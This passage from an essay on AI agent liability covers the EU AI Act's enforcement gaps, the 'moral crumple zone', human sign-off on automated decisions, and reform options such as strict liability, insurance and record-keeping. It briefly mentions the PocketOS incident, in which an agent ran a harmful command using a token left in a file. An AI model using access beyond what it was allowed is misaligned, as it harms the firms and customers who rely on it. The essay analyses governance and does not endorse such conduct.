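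Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the reliance on intended use, because an agent's risks can change when someone gives it a new tool or permission. The maker of the agent software may not know about the change, and the firm may know too little about the model to judge its possible effects. As a first step, they suggest that one central body collect the information companies already report under the Act.

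The Act also gives individuals no right to sue over a breach, although they may be able to sue under other EU laws. National authorities and the AI Office can impose fines and order a system's withdrawal, but they need enough staff to notice breaches. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees across six units in late 2025, while METR, an organisation that mostly evaluates the risks of AI agents, had 30 for that work alone.

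### The person nearest the machine

Inside a firm, the person who has to answer for an agent may have had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human nearest an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

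Suppose the firm adds a clerk who must approve every payment by the Buyer. The clerk sees the supplier's name and the price but no delivery date, and has 200 payments to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. When the part arrives late, the record shows that a human approved the purchase. This makes it look as though somebody had checked for the mistake, but the clerk could not have caught it without seeing the delivery date.

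In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, an article from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, presents the crash as a case where no single culprit stood out. Prosecutors, however, charged only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed both the software and the arrangement that relied on one person to stay alert, and it faced no criminal charge.

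A company can also defend itself by pointing to its human staff. In a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of a prediction tool, patients allege that the tool led the insurer to deny care their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. To test such a claim, a court has to find out what the reviewers could see and how freely they could depart from the tool's output.

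In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the systems they used in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors made the final decisions and answered for them. But at the banks, automated systems approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the results. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. Some staff knew of circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy after a medical emergency, but had few ways to correct the decision.

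In the management cases, workers could sometimes reject the system's recommendation but then had to justify themselves, while those who followed it did not. So a formal right to overrule a system may be of little use if exercising it is burdensome. Lee and colleagues call the bank workers' position an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that people still answer for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to the AI. They chose their 16 participants to illustrate contrasting situations, so the interviews cannot show how common the problem is. The systems they studied included older kinds of software as well as language-model agents.

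A larger field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology found a similar pattern. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years on the research and reported in July 2026 that firms expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made. Where workers could not keep learning from the people they spoke to, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

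### The case for a named owner

Many advisers nevertheless want a named person responsible for every agent. CDO Magazine tells firms to retire any agent they can't tie to a specific person or team, and to make sure they can revoke an agent's access everywhere with one action. This advice is sound because when nobody owns an agent, each department can assume that another is watching it, and nobody knows whom to call in an emergency. The sepsis experiment, in which one safety lead did better than eight coders who were all responsible, gives the advice some support, although it tested AI agents rather than people.

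In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel whether it agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 experts who responded, 21 agreed, five disagreed and three were neutral, according to SmarterArticles. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that the more people speak as if agents decide, the easier it becomes for firms and governments to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University disagreed that such governance must fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management accepted treating agents as autonomous except in high-stakes decisions.

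The vote records opinion, and the statement can be read in more than one way. For example, a firm can treat an agent as a decision-maker when it designs tests and permissions without thinking that the agent can take the blame. The organisers' advice is more useful than the percentage. They recommend naming a human accountable for every decision, but also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles describes a tension between the two, because naming a person is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first.

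The tension is smaller if the owner has real powers. In the case of the late part, an owner would need to see the original offers, have time to read them, and be able to hold the payment and change the agents' instructions. An owner without those powers is in the same position as the clerk. *Who should own AI?* (Smith, 2026) similarly concludes from a survey of 2,891 European leaders that governance depends less on naming an owner than on settling who has the right to make which decisions.

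Naming an owner inside the firm doesn't usually change the firm's legal liability. The customer with the idle packing line would still claim against the firm. The owner more often risks dismissal or a damaged career than a legal claim. This gives the owner a strong reason to be careful, but if only the owner suffers, the managers who set the budget and deadlines have less reason to be careful.

### Who would take more care

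Proposals for reform differ in whose behaviour they would change.

| Proposal | Who gains a reason to take care | Who may still be careless |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for deployers | The firm that chooses the task and the agents | Developers and tool makers whose contracts protect them |
| Liability that follows control | Whoever can direct, restrict or stop the agent | Companies that avoid having control |
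| Insurance | Firms whose premiums depend on their precautions | Firms that pay the same premium whatever they do |
| Mandatory records | Anyone whose conduct the records would expose | Companies that face no claim or penalty afterwards |

Under strict liability, the deployer would pay for the harm however careful it had been. This handles the two $5 precautions better than negligence does, because the deployer would face the whole expected loss of $4,000 per purchase. It would therefore have every reason to spend the $10 for both, even if that meant paying the market-data company to take one of them. It would also have a reason not to use agents for tasks where they do more harm than good.

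But the firm has to know which changes are needed, and a small firm has little power to make a large developer carry them out. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a developer can reduce some risks in the model itself more reliably than its customers could separately. A developer that pays for none of the harm has less reason to reduce those risks. Strict liability is also much weaker against a firm that would go bankrupt before paying.

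A group at Harvard has proposed instead that whoever controls an AI agent should be liable for it. To assign that liability, the group would sort agents much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, according to SmarterArticles. In the PocketOS case, both the company that left the token in a file and one that could have blocked the command could be liable. But if being able to stop an agent makes a company liable, a software maker may prefer to sell an agent that it cannot stop. A court could discourage this by also counting control that the company could reasonably have kept.

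Insurance spreads the cost of accidents and ensures that somebody can pay. It makes firms more careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions, such as requiring a delivery date before the Buyer can pay, and charge less for good ones. AI agents are harder to insure because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A single flaw could lead to claims from thousands of firms in the same week, which an insurer can absorb much less easily than scattered accidents.

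Records affect behaviour indirectly, by making the other three proposals easier to apply. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes evidence that a firm followed a procedure, such as the clerk's approval, from evidence that would let someone reconstruct a decision and judge it. Of the six kinds of record Solozobov assessed, systems based on fixed rules could fully supply five, and systems of AI agents could fully supply none. These results come from analysing typical designs, not from measuring real firms, and better logging would change them.

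A duty to keep records also needs a penalty for losing them, since a company whose records would show its own carelessness has a reason to keep poor ones. The Product Liability Directive creates this kind of penalty, because a company that withholds evidence risks having the court presume a defect. That would give the companies behind the Scout and the Buyer a reason to produce their traces, but only to an individual with a claim that the directive covers.
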